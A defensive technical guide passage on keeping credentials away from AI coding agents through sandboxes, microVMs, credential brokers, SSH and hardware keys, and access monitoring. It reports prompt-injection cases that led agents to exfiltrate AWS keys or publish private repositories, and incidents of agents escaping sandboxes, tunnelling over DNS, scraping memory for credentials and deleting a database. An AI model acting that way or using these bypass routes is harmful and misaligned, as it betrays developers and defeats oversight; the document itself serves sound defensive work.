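Environment variables need separate treatment because they have no path. The `sandbox.credentials` setting can remove named variables before each sandboxed command runs. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes credentials from the environment of all subprocesses, including those outside the sandbox.

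### A harmless test

A developer can test the rules with dummy files that contain no secret:

1. In an ordinary terminal, create `~/read-test.txt` and `~/.aws/read-test.txt`, each with one harmless word in it.
2. Ask Claude to open the second file with its Read tool. The permission rule should refuse.
3. Save a short script in the project that prints both files, and ask Claude to run it. The first word should appear. The second shouldn't, because the sandbox blocks that file.
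4. Ask Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create a file in the home directory. This should fail if the sandbox is on.
5. Delete the script and the test files.

The script matters because permission rules check the text of a command, not the files the script opens. If the script can't print the second file, the operating system is blocking the read. On a Mac, the error is usually "Operation not permitted". On Linux, the file may seem missing or empty.

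A refusal by the model doesn't show whether the rules work. Typing the commands at Claude Code's `!` prompt isn't a reliable test either, because it usually runs them outside the sandbox.

### OpenAI Codex

Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs local commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits writes to the workspace (the project folder and temporary folders). Codex recommends a read-only mode for folders without version control. This mode prevents changes to files, but the agent can still read secrets.

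OpenAI lists no comparable default limit on reads. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a newer feature still in beta, which can add one. This profile, adapted from OpenAI's examples, limits commands to the workspace and the system files that common tools need:

```toml
default_permissions = "project-only"

[permissions.project-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-only.filesystem]
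":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.project-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
"**/.env.*" = "deny"
```

Here `:root` means the whole disk and `:minimal` means the system files. The more specific rule takes precedence, so the project stays readable and writable. OpenAI's examples use only the first `.env` pattern, which doesn't match names such as `.env.local`. The second pattern covers those, though it also hides harmless templates such as `.env.example`.

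This profile doesn't need a list of credential files. When it fails, it usually stops a tool from working, because many developers install languages and tools in their home directory. The developer then has to add an exception, which should be narrow. For example, Rust's `~/.cargo` folder contains both programs and the login for Rust's package registry, so it is safer to allow only `~/.cargo/bin`.

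Codex can run one command in the sandbox without involving a model. On a Mac, this command should fail to print the dummy file:

```text
codex sandbox macos --permissions-profile project-only cat ~/.aws/read-test.txt
```

The developer should then run the same command on an ordinary project file, and the command should work. On Linux and Windows, the second word of the command changes to `linux` or `windows`.

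Codex normally ignores the profile and uses its older sandbox settings if `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file it loads, or if the developer starts it with `--sandbox`. There is no obvious sign of this, so the developer might see the deny rules in the file and assume they work.

Profiles apply to local commands. Separate controls cover MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools and commands the developer has approved to run outside the sandbox.

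The two products also differ by platform.

| Platform | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt; refuses a command if it can't enforce the profile |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |
| Windows Subsystem for Linux, version 2 | Same as Linux | Same as Linux |
| Windows itself | No sandbox | Separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules, or a weaker fallback |

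On Linux and Windows, Codex finds the files that match a pattern such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts. With the depth limit in the example, it may miss files more than three folders down, and it probably won't cover a matching file that appears later. A developer with deeply nested projects should raise the limit or list the files by name.

### Why file limits need network limits

Blocking reads protects only the files the developer remembered to block. If they missed one, a network limit may still stop an agent under prompt injection from sending it out. But an agent with network limits and free access to files could add commands to a shell startup file, and those commands would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opened a terminal. For these reasons, Anthropic says that a sandbox needs both file and network limits.

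In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed ones, which is empty at first. When a command needs a new host, the developer can allow that host for the session or permanently. Programs that can't use the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect to the network.

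An allowlist limits where the agent can send data but not what it sends. If the list includes `github.com`, the agent can upload as well as download, and the s1ngularity malware uploaded its stolen data to GitHub. The proxy also relies on the hostname the program supplies and normally doesn't look inside encrypted connections. Anthropic warns that hostile code may therefore be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list, and suggests that anyone who needs a stronger limit use a custom proxy that inspects the traffic.

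The allowlist doesn't apply to Claude Code's own web-fetching tool, which follows permission rules instead. Lee, Kim and colleagues found a flaw in Cursor that allowed stolen SSH keys to be sent out through this kind of tool. If the developer turns off approval prompts with the `bypassPermissions` mode, sandboxed commands can also connect to hosts outside the allowlist, unless `strictAllowlist` is set to true.

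Filters can also miss a whole type of traffic. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026. A research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because the network filter didn't cover DNS traffic.

As Anthropic points out, a sandbox also doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model provider.

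### Containers and micro-virtual machines

A container or virtual machine can put the whole agent, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers, behind one boundary. The developer gives the container or virtual machine access to the project folder but not the home directory.

A container has its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel might let a program escape the container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and has fewer parts to attack.

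*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes microVMs as stronger than containers, but says that comparing a microVM with Seatbelt is harder and depends on the kind of attack. All three block an agent's ordinary attempt to open `~/.aws/credentials` if the developer sets them up correctly. The extra strength matters most when an agent or malware is trying to escape. Prasakis notes that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape a test sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

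Three research projects give the agent a project in different ways:

| Project | Boundary | How the agent gets the project | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terok | Container, or an experimental microVM | A separate Git repository for each task | Denied unless the user allows a destination |
| SideKernel | MicroVM on a Mac | The current folder, shared with the host | Open, with a switch that blocks everything except Claude's model service |
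| Tracekit Box | MicroVM on Linux | A copy without credential files | No network card; a host program checks each connection |

Vyskočil and colleagues, who developed Terok, treat container escape as out of scope. Terok's separate repository protects the project's history as well as its secrets, because the developer reviews the agent's work before passing it on. SideKernel is the most convenient of the three, but a `.env` file in the current folder goes into the microVM with the rest of the folder.

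Tracekit Box leaves out files with names such as `.env`, `.npmrc` and `*.key`, even if Git tracks them. It also won't start if any project file contains a secret that the developer has registered with it. An unregistered password in a file with an ordinary name would still be included.

Docker Sandboxes is a free but closed-source product that also runs agents in microVMs. Each microVM has its own copy of Docker, which is useful because Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Developers who use that sandbox usually have to run Docker commands outside it, with full access to the computer. In Prasakis's comparison of five microVM tools, Docker Sandboxes was the only one that listed the domains an agent had contacted.

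Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a research preview, is a lighter option for developers who don't want a container. It runs the entire Claude Code process inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so the limits also cover file tools and MCP servers. By default it blocks network access and most writes, but the developer has to list the credential files it should hide.

### What isolation costs and who uses it

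None of the three projects has properly measured how much its isolation slows an agent down. Ghosh ran 13 checks of Tracekit Box, which all passed and took 28.5 seconds in total. That time is a poor measure of speed because it includes downloading the system image, starting the microVM, installing a package and several deliberate waits. The check that ran one simple command took 0.06 seconds. Ghosh says he hasn't benchmarked startup time or command overhead. He also says nobody has yet put a capable agent inside and told it to escape.

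*Sandlock* (2026) argues that setting up a container or microVM can be excessive for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. The setup time matters if every command gets a new container, but a coding agent usually keeps one for a whole session, so it is a small part of an hour's work.

Prasakis's survey suggests that inconvenience is a bigger problem than speed. Of 33 people who had used an isolated environment for their coding agent, four said it was slow. Eight complained about having to set up their tools and logins again, eight about network connections and ports, and seven about sharing files. Seven of the 33 had stopped using an isolated environment, and six of those said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

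Of the 68 coding agent users in the survey, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in an isolated environment and 35 (51.5%) had never done so. Most of those 35 said they hadn't considered it. Prasakis found the respondents through his own contacts and university groups, and a third of them work in security, so he thinks isolation is probably much less common among users in general.

The survey may also have missed some people who use built-in sandboxes. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used an isolated environment said one reason was that their agent's own sandboxing was enough. If all seven had it switched on, the share of current users would be about 49%. But 87% of the respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have had less protection than they thought.

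### How blocking fails in ordinary use

#### The list is incomplete

The Claude Code configuration above blocks six locations, whereas the August version of the Shai-Hulud worm searched hundreds. Most of those are for software the example laptop doesn't have, but a new tool can add a credential file at any time. So the developer has to update the list after each inventory or use a configuration that blocks everything outside the project.

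Path rules also don't cover the keychain or an SSH agent. A command may still be able to use them, depending on the system services the sandbox lets it reach. On a Mac, the developer can test keychain access by creating a dummy entry and checking whether the AI agent can retrieve it.

#### An exception is too broad

Some tools don't work inside a sandbox, so developers let them run outside it, which Claude Code allows through its `excludedCommands` setting. On a Mac, the GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform tools may fail to make secure connections inside the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests excluding them. These tools have saved logins, so excluding them can give the agent the access the developer was trying to block.

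A sandbox exception for `docker *` covers everything Docker can do, including opening folders anywhere on the computer. If the developer exempts a script inside the project, the agent can edit the script before running it. Narrow exceptions are safer, such as one for `docker compose ps`, which only lists running containers. If a tool only needs one more folder or website, the developer can usually allow that and keep the tool in the sandbox.

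Approval rules can have a similar effect. With Claude Code's default settings, a rule that allows `curl` without a prompt also lets the agent retry a failed `curl` command outside the sandbox. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting in the sample configuration prevents this.

#### The sandbox isn't running

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one. This happens on native Windows, and on Linux machines without bubblewrap or `socat`, the program that connects the sandbox to the proxy. The default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later also stops bubblewrap from working until the user adds an exception. A developer who copies settings from a Mac to one of these machines may have every deny rule but no sandbox. With `failIfUnavailable` set, Claude Code won't start without a sandbox, which is inconvenient but makes the problem obvious.

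Codex fails more safely in one respect, because it won't run a command if the system can't enforce the selected profile. But both products can run with the sandbox switched off, and developers sometimes do this inside a container where the sandbox won't start, which leaves the container as the only protection. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can then steal anything inside the container, including the Codex login.

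#### The container includes the home directory

When a build inside a container can't find a tool or a login, the quickest fix is to share the whole home directory with it. The container then doesn't stop an agent from reading the credentials there, though it may still look isolated. Sharing only `~/.aws` or `~/.ssh` still exposes the credentials in that directory. Sharing Docker's control socket is worse, because a program that can use it can start a new container with access to any of the host's files.

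Editors can also bring credentials into a separate machine, as VS Code did for the developer running OpenClaw. A useful check before starting an AI agent is to open a terminal inside the container or virtual machine, with the editor connected, and list the home directory, the shared folders, the names of the environment variables and the keys available through an SSH agent. The editor should be connected because it may add credentials that were not there before.

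## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot copy

An agent that can't read any credential files can't open a pull request, query the test database or fetch code from a private repository. The usual quick fix is to add an exception to the sandbox, which lets the agent log in but also lets it copy the secret. Several tools can let an agent use a credential without being able to copy it.

Password managers, credential brokers and security chips differ in how far they keep a secret from the agent. A password manager can pass the secret only to the command that needs it, which keeps it out of the model's context. A credential broker keeps the secret outside the sandbox and adds it to requests as they leave. A security chip creates a key that it never releases to any program, and returns only signatures.

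### Passing a secret to one command

The `op run` command in the password manager 1Password supplies secrets when a program starts. In the project's `.env` file, the developer replaces each password with a reference such as `op://app-dev/db/password`, which identifies the vault, item and field. An agent that opens this file sees only the references, so it can't leak the passwords by committing the file.

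To run the tests, the agent puts `op run` in front of the usual command. The tool looks up the references and starts the tests as a subprocess with the real passwords in its environment variables, which disappear when the subprocess ends. If the subprocess prints a password, `op run` replaces it with a short notice that 1Password has concealed it.

This works well against accidents such as a debug message that contains a password, but it covers only terminal output. If a failing test writes its settings to a log file, that file contains the real password, and the agent may well open it. An agent can also turn off the concealment with `--no-masking` and choose which program `op run` starts.

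According to NSHipster, a site for Apple developers, 1Password asks for Touch ID the first time someone uses `op run`. After that, other processes in the authorised terminal session can probably request secrets too, including ones the task doesn't need. 1Password recommends a service account that can open only selected vaults. For the shop in the example, a vault containing just the test database's password would be enough. A service account logs in with its own token, and any program that finds it can open the same vault, so production passwords don't belong in that vault.

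AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a plugin for Claude Code, Codex and other agents that works with Secrets Manager, AWS's online store for secrets. The plugin includes written instructions for the agent to put a reference to the secret in its command and run the command through a wrapper script called `asm-exec`, which fetches the secret and starts the real command with it. The plugin also installs a hook that checks each tool call before it runs and blocks direct requests for a secret, whether they go through AWS's command-line tool, a script, an MCP server or the local program that caches secrets. After a blocked request, the agent gets a message telling it to use the wrapper.

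AWS calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". The AWS login behind the wrapper has permission to read the secret, so an agent that can use that login can read the secret by any route the hook doesn't recognise, such as a script that disguises the request. The wrapper also passes the secret in the command's arguments, which other programs on the machine can usually see. AWS doesn't mention concealing output, so a command that repeats its arguments in an error message would presumably show the secret to the model. The hook loads when a session starts, so a developer who installs the plugin mid-session has to restart the agent.

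Both tools suit a well-meaning agent. They block the most common way for a password to reach the model provider and the session transcript. But they would not have stopped the early versions of Claude Mythos Preview that searched other programs' memory for credentials.

### One request through a credential broker

Claude Code's sandbox proxy can act as a credential broker. The developer "masks" a credential, and sandboxed commands then receive a placeholder instead. Suppose the agent has to open a pull request, the developer keeps a GitHub token in the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`, and the settings mask that variable for `api.github.com`. The request goes as follows:

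1. Before the command starts, Claude Code replaces the token in its environment with a placeholder that is different in every session.
2. The command puts the placeholder where the token would normally go and sends its request to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that `api.github.com` is on the sandbox's list of allowed domains.
4. It decrypts the request and finds the placeholder.
5. It checks that `api.github.com` is also on the list of hosts that may receive this particular token, which the settings call `injectHosts`. If it is, the proxy swaps in the real token.
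6. It encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which treats it as an ordinary login.
7. GitHub's reply comes back through the proxy to the command.

If the agent sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets a string that GitHub rejects. The placeholder is just as useless in a transcript, an error message or a public commit.

#### Decrypting the traffic

Step 4 is normally impossible because web encryption prevents anything between a command and GitHub from reading the request. The experimental setting `network.tlsTerminate` makes it possible by ending the command's encrypted connection at the proxy, which opens a second one to GitHub. The command must trust a certificate that the proxy presents in GitHub's name. The proxy can read everything sandboxed commands send this way, but it runs on the developer's own machine, so no outside company gains access.

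Forgetting this setting is harmless. GitHub receives the placeholder and refuses the login, and `claude doctor` displays a warning. Other mistakes can expose the secret:

- If the developer leaves out `injectHosts`, the proxy will put the real token in requests to any allowed domain.
- When masking a file, the developer can supply a pattern that picks out the secret part. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the mask on Linux, and sandboxed commands can read the real file. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` prevents this.
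- Hooks, local MCP servers and commands that the developer has excluded from the sandbox don't get the placeholder. They may receive the real token.

A repository's own settings can't mask a credential, because a mask also authorises the proxy to send the real credential somewhere, and a hostile repository could choose the destination.

Masking is of little use for database passwords. Claude Code can replace just the password inside a connection string, but most database drivers can't connect from inside the sandbox. The shop is better off with an account that can read only test data.

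#### Re-signing AWS requests

AWS requests need different treatment because they don't contain the secret access key. The AWS tool uses the key to calculate a signature over the request, and AWS repeats the calculation to check the signature. If the tool has only a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and swapping text in the request can't correct it.

Claude Code's proxy therefore detects the placeholder for the access key's ID and signs the request again with the real key. The developer has to mask both the ID and the secret key. If they mask only the secret key, the request contains the real ID, so the proxy doesn't re-sign it and AWS rejects it. For temporary credentials, the developer also masks the session token. Claude Code links the three values automatically if they have their usual variable names.

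Anthropic lists three kinds of request that the proxy can't re-sign: streaming uploads, requests in the newer SigV4A signature format, and presigned URLs. A presigned URL is a web address with a built-in signature that lets anyone who has it fetch or upload a file until the address expires. An agent with a real AWS key can create one without contacting AWS and send it to someone else. Masking the key protects the developer from this, because the proxy can't re-sign the agent's URL and it doesn't work without a valid signature.

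NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes another broker that signs AWS requests outside the sandbox. It can hold a request of up to 10 MiB in memory and sign all of it, because Amazon's model service Bedrock requires the whole request to be signed. For large uploads, it can sign only the headers and pass the contents through.

#### The difference on a Mac

Claude Code can mask environment variables on Linux and macOS, but it can mask files only on Linux, including the Windows Subsystem for Linux. On Linux, a sandboxed command that opens GitHub's `hosts.yml` reads a copy with a placeholder instead of the credential. On a Mac, the command can't open the file, so any tool that logs in with it stops working in the sandbox.

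The owner of the example MacBook would have to put the GitHub token in an environment variable. GitHub's tool may still fail in the Mac sandbox, and running it outside the sandbox would give it the real login. Environment variables also work poorly for AWS credentials from `aws login`, because the copy doesn't change when the AWS tool renews the credentials.

A developer should test a mask with a dummy value before using a real one. The obvious test is to have Claude print the variable, which would write a real secret into the transcript if the mask weren't working.

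#### Brokers around the whole agent

In Docker Sandboxes, the entire agent runs in a microVM, so its file tools see placeholders too. The real credentials stay in the host's keychain. In Docker's demonstration, printing an API key's variable inside a sandbox outputs only `proxy-managed`. In the same test, Docker finds a GitHub credential but won't supply it because the developer hasn't allowed any domain for it.

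This arrangement can also hide the key an agent uses to reach its own model provider. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent under an attacker's control may leak this key, so it has to be hidden from the agent itself. Their system, Terok, keeps secrets in a vault outside the agent's container and uses a proxy to add them to requests. It encrypts the vault with the computer's security chip if there is one.

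Some logins bypass a broker because the service sends back a new token. Docker normally hides these tokens too, but the OAuth passthrough setting lets the real token into the sandbox. A developer who adds support for a new service should check that setting first.

Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a similar broker for the company's Hermes agent, and Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes one for sandboxes that run on Cloudflare's servers. All these accounts come from the companies or researchers who built the brokers, and independent tests would be more convincing. One reason for caution is that Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the established isolation software the company used held up, but its own proxy failed.

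### Keys that sign without leaving their store

A developer who logs in to servers with SSH doesn't need a broker, because an SSH agent already provides signatures without handing over the key. *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* recommends a separate SSH agent for the AI agent's sandbox, with only limited keys loaded. The developer starts this SSH agent, adds a read-only deploy key, and launches the AI agent from the same environment. Afterwards, the developer can end the access immediately by stopping the SSH agent, without replacing the key.

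The article claims that even a fully compromised AI agent can't steal the private key this way, but that is true only if the AI agent can't get the key from somewhere else. Loading a key into an SSH agent leaves the original file on disk, and if that file has no passphrase, the key is as easy to steal as before. The developer therefore still has to hide `~/.ssh` from the AI agent.

Claude Code's sandbox makes it harder than it should be to let an agent use an SSH key it cannot copy. On Linux, the optional filter that blocks Unix sockets also blocks the SSH agent, and Anthropic notes that Git then needs a readable key file. Allowing all Unix sockets restores access to the SSH agent but may also expose Docker's control socket. On a Mac, Git can't use SSH inside the sandbox at all. A container with its own SSH agent avoids both problems.

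#### Confirming each use

If the developer loads a key with `ssh-add -c`, OpenSSH's `ssh-agent` opens a dialog each time a program requests a signature, and signs only if the developer accepts. On a Mac, the developer may have to install a separate program to display the dialog.

The dialog can't show what the AI agent is about to do. SSH checks the user's identity before the client sends a command, so the dialog looks the same whether the agent is going to read a log or delete a database. A dialog that appears while nobody is working is still a clear warning. OpenSSH 8.9 and later can restrict a loaded key to particular servers with `ssh-add -h`, which limits the harm from a mistaken approval.

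#### Security keys and secure chips

An ordinary SSH agent keeps the private key in memory, where a program with enough access may be able to read it. A hardware security key or the Mac's Secure Enclave keeps the private key inside the hardware, so even malware with full control of the computer can only request signatures, not copy the key.

OpenSSH's security-key types require a touch for each signature by default, and the developer can require a PIN as well. On a Mac, the app Secretive can require Touch ID for a key in the Secure Enclave. A touch shows that someone is at the computer, but not that they know which program made the request. Malware could wait until the developer pushes code and send its own request at the same moment. The developer would probably notice the extra request for a touch, though perhaps not when busy.

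Hardware protects only logins that use signatures. A GitHub token or a model provider's API key has to reach the service as text, so something outside the chip has to hold it. Brokers will be necessary as long as services issue such secrets.

### Misuse without theft

An agent that can't copy a key can still do damage with it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't need to send the hosting token anywhere. If a broker had added the token to the same command, the command would still have deleted the database.

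Attackers can also misuse a credential without copying it. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, someone planted instructions in an issue in a public GitHub repository. A coding agent that read the issue used its GitHub MCP server to open the victim's private repositories, then published their contents in a public pull request. The token stayed where it was stored, and all the traffic went to GitHub.

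Preventing copies still limits what a thief can do later and from elsewhere. In the s1ngularity attack, placeholders or hardware-held keys would have been useless to the attackers by the time they exposed victims' private repositories. Such credentials would not have prevented the first upload, because the malware used the developer's own GitHub login from the developer's machine.

#### Limiting destinations

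Limiting an agent's network destinations works well against attacks that make it send a file to an attacker's server. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this attack by persuading a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed ordinary setup steps, with a request hidden among them to read the AWS credential file and send it to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the file 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little basis for flagging it as an attack. A network limit would have blocked the transfer, and a masked file would have given the attacker a placeholder.

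A list of allowed sites doesn't restrict which accounts on those sites can receive data. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. An attacker's file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers to work.

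Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy check the credential as well as the destination. It now accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session token that Cowork gave to that virtual machine. The same check would be useful for GitHub, where an attacker can easily supply a token for their own account. Claude Code's masking replaces placeholders but doesn't filter the rest of the request, so a command can still use any other token it finds.

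#### Limiting permissions

Narrow permissions limit misuse more directly. If the token in the GitHub attack had covered only the public repository, the agent would have had no private code to publish. This limit holds even against a clever agent because the service enforces it.

Some brokers can pass on broad permissions without the developer noticing. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, lets code in its sandboxes call one of its services without an API key. In `INHERIT` mode, the code gets the permissions of whoever created the sandbox. In `EXPLICIT` mode, the developer lists the permissions it gets, which takes longer but is much safer.

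An agent with permission to create AWS keys can use a masked key to request a new one, and AWS will return the new secret in its reply. Anthropic describes masking only for outbound requests, so the agent would presumably receive a real key that it could copy. This is another reason not to let the agent's login create credentials.

Narrow permissions can't block bad uses of an action while allowing good ones. For example, an agent allowed to push code to one repository can push a back door to it.

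#### Asking a person

A person who looks can sometimes tell the difference. But users accept nearly all of Claude Code's approval prompts, and Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be watching the work as a whole instead of each step. That is a reasonable way to catch an agent that drifts off course, but a single harmful request takes less than a second and can finish before anyone interrupts it.

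Anthropic says the model that reviews actions in auto mode catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If misses were independent, an agent that attempted five overreaching actions would get at least one through about 61% of the time. Misses are probably not independent, since an action that gets past the model once may get past it again.

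It seems more promising to ask the developer less often, and about something they can judge. With Terok's separate repository, the developer reviews one finished change instead of approving fifty commands, and the agent never needs a credential that can change the real repository. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that reviewing the agent's work isn't easy, especially if the agent tries to hide something.

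Confirmation is most useful for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package, deleting a database or changing who has access. A developer who sees only two requests a week is more likely to read them.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan, an independent researcher, combined several of these ideas in the Agent Authenticator, a design he published in November 2026. It adapts passkeys, the login keys that phones and computers hold for people. A passkey works only on the site it was made for, and the browser checks the site, so a fake page can't trick the user into logging in. But a passkey needs a human gesture each time, so it doesn't suit an agent that works alone.

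The authenticator is a background program that runs outside the agent's account or sandbox and keeps a separate key for each service in secure hardware. Before the agent can use a key, the developer signs a "mandate" with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. If the agent wants to publish a package, the process would be:

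1. The program that runs the agent opens a connection to the package registry and reads the registry's address from that connection. The model can't supply a different address.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this registry and this action.
3. Because the mandate requires approval for publishing, the authenticator sends a description of this one release to the developer's phone.
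4. The developer approves it with a passkey. The approval is valid only for this release.
5. The authenticator signs the request, and the registry checks the signature, the mandate and the approval.
6. The registry issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

The approval on the phone clearly improves on SSH's dialog because the developer sees the action as well as the key. The mandate also lets routine work continue without prompts. An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but only with the same limits or tighter ones.

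Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of how well it works or whether people would accept it. He judges that the design would have blocked both the s1ngularity theft and the Shai-Hulud worm. The s1ngularity theft would have failed, he reasons, because there would have been no credentials on disk to steal. That assumes the developer has removed every old token and every service has adopted the new scheme. For services that haven't, the authenticator would act as an ordinary broker and hold their tokens itself.

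The design also doesn't fully protect against malware on the same machine. The authenticator signs only for programs that it started, directly or indirectly, but most desktop systems can't prove which program sent a request. If an agent installs an infected package, the malware runs as a subprocess of the agent, so it passes this check and can do whatever the mandate allows without approval. Ganesan accepts that an agent under prompt injection can misuse permitted services and that people may stop reading the approval requests.

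Parts of the design are available now. Security keys protect SSH logins, and npm's staged publishing has a maintainer approve each release. Services still lack a common way to recognise an agent, check its mandate and identify who approved the action.

### What each method stops

The table assumes the developer has hidden the original credential files from the agent. "Malware" means a program running as the developer, either inside or outside the agent's sandbox.

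| Method | Well-meaning agent | Agent steered by prompt injection | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| `op run` or `asm-exec` | Keeps most secrets out of the model's context | Little protection, because the agent can choose a command that reveals the secret | Little protection once the developer has unlocked the store |
| Claude Code masking | Sandboxed commands see a placeholder | Stops copying by sandboxed commands; allows misuse of permitted services | Stops copying inside the sandbox; no effect outside it |
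| Broker around the whole agent | The agent and all its tools see a placeholder | Stops copying; allows misuse of permitted services | Stops copying inside the sandbox; no effect outside it |
| SSH agent | The agent can log in without reading the key | Stops copying; allows silent use | Allows silent use; may copy the key file if it is outside the sandbox |
| SSH agent with confirmation | The developer can refuse a login | Stops silent use; a mistaken approval allows any command the account may run | Stops silent use through the SSH agent, but not copying of the key file |
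| Security key or secure chip that requires a touch | The agent can log in only with the developer present | Stops copying and silent use | Stops copying and silent use, but the developer may approve the wrong request |
| Agent Authenticator (proposed) | Would limit the agent to the actions in its mandate | Would stop copying and actions outside the mandate | Would stop copying; malware the agent starts could use the mandate |

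## Monitoring access to credential files and keychains

A careful setup can still fail if a deny list misses a file, a developer installs an infected package outside the sandbox, or an agent does harm with a key it can't copy. Monitoring doesn't prevent these failures, but a developer who learns of a theft within minutes can revoke the credential before the thief does much with it. Linux, macOS and Windows can all record which program opened a credential file. Identifying a theft in those records is harder, because a developer's ordinary tools open the same files all day.

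### What the operating system can record

| Record | What it captures | What it costs | Reads it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit subsystem | User, program and parent process for each opening of a listed file | Root access to set up; little load if the list is short | Files that aren't on the list |
| eBPF on Linux | The same, plus the chain of programs that led to it | Monitoring software with root access, and rules to maintain | Opens through kernel interfaces that the software doesn't cover |
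| Endpoint Security on macOS | The file, the program and its code signature | Specially signed software with Full Disk Access | Keychain entries that macOS releases on request |
| Event 4663 on Windows | The file, the user and the program | An audit policy, plus a setting on each file or folder | Files without that setting |
| Event 16385 on Windows | The process that asked Windows to decrypt data | A debug log that is off by default | Secrets in plain text |
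| The agent's tool log | Each tool call and, if enabled, the prompt behind it | Setup on every machine, and some of the developer's privacy | Files opened by the programs a command starts; malware outside the agent |

The Linux kernel's audit subsystem writes a record whenever a process does something that an administrator has listed. This rule covers attempts to open one file for reading:

```text
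-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/home/dev/.aws/credentials -F perm=r -F key=cloud-cred
```

Loading the rule requires root access, so an AI agent running as an ordinary user can't remove it. The kernel records when a program opens the file but not each read, so the log doesn't show how much the program read or what it did with the contents. A rule for a whole home directory could produce thousands of records during one software build, so it is better to list the files from the inventory.

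eBPF lets an administrator run small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel, for example each time a process opens a file. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recommend it for watching coding agents because the agent can't influence what the kernel reports. They work for Sysdig, which sells monitoring based on Falco, an open-source tool that uses eBPF. Some eBPF tools have missed files opened through io_uring, a newer way for Linux programs to send requests to the kernel, so a buyer should ask about it.

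On a Mac, FSEvents is the older and easier source of file events, but it reports only changes, so it misses a program that just reads a key. Endpoint Security, Apple's interface for security products, does report reads. Kramer explains that osquery, a free tool that presents system activity as database tables, can use Endpoint Security only in a suitably signed build with Full Disk Access. The macOS command `eslogger` prints Endpoint Security events for a quick look, but its output is far too long to read every day.

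Windows doesn't log file reads until an administrator turns on the "Audit File System" policy and marks each file or folder to watch. TrustedSec's *When on Workstation Do as the Local Browsers Do* notes that marking specific folders, instead of a program's whole data folder, reduces false positives. Kramer used this method to confirm that a program had read Codex's login file.

File-access logs don't show when a program gets or uses a credential without opening a file. An AI agent may inherit a key in an environment variable, request a signature from an SSH agent, or search another program's memory. If it runs GitHub's command-line tool to print the stored token, the log shows only that tool opening its own file, as it does many times a day.

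### Keychain requests

Windows can log requests to DPAPI, the service that encrypts many saved secrets. Google (2024) describes how to use this log to detect programs that steal passwords from Chrome. Event 4693 is of little use because it always records the same Windows system process. The newer event 16385 identifies the process that made the request and includes a label for the data, such as "Google Chrome".

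Event 16385 contains a process ID but no program name, and Windows reuses process IDs. Defenders therefore also have to log each process start and find the latest one with that ID before the decryption. Google tried this on one publicly available password stealer written in Python, and the two events together identified the Python program. The test shows that the method works, but it doesn't measure how often the method would catch real attacks or raise false alarms. The log also contains only the program's path, so malware that injects itself into Chrome would look like Chrome.

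Windows has a separate event, 5379, for Credential Manager, which developer tools often use. Ordinary programs trigger this event often, so alerting on every occurrence would be useless.

macOS doesn't seem to offer defenders an equivalent event for its keychain. They can log each time a program starts Apple's `security` tool, which is how Silverfort says other programs can get Claude Code's login. A program that calls Apple's keychain functions directly doesn't start that tool. Endpoint Security can also show an unfamiliar program opening the keychain file itself, which is what Atomic Stealer does when it copies the file.

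Linux desktops send keychain requests over a shared message system called D-Bus, where a monitor can record them. But some programs receive the secret unencrypted in the reply, so a log of full messages may contain the developer's passwords.

### The agent's own log

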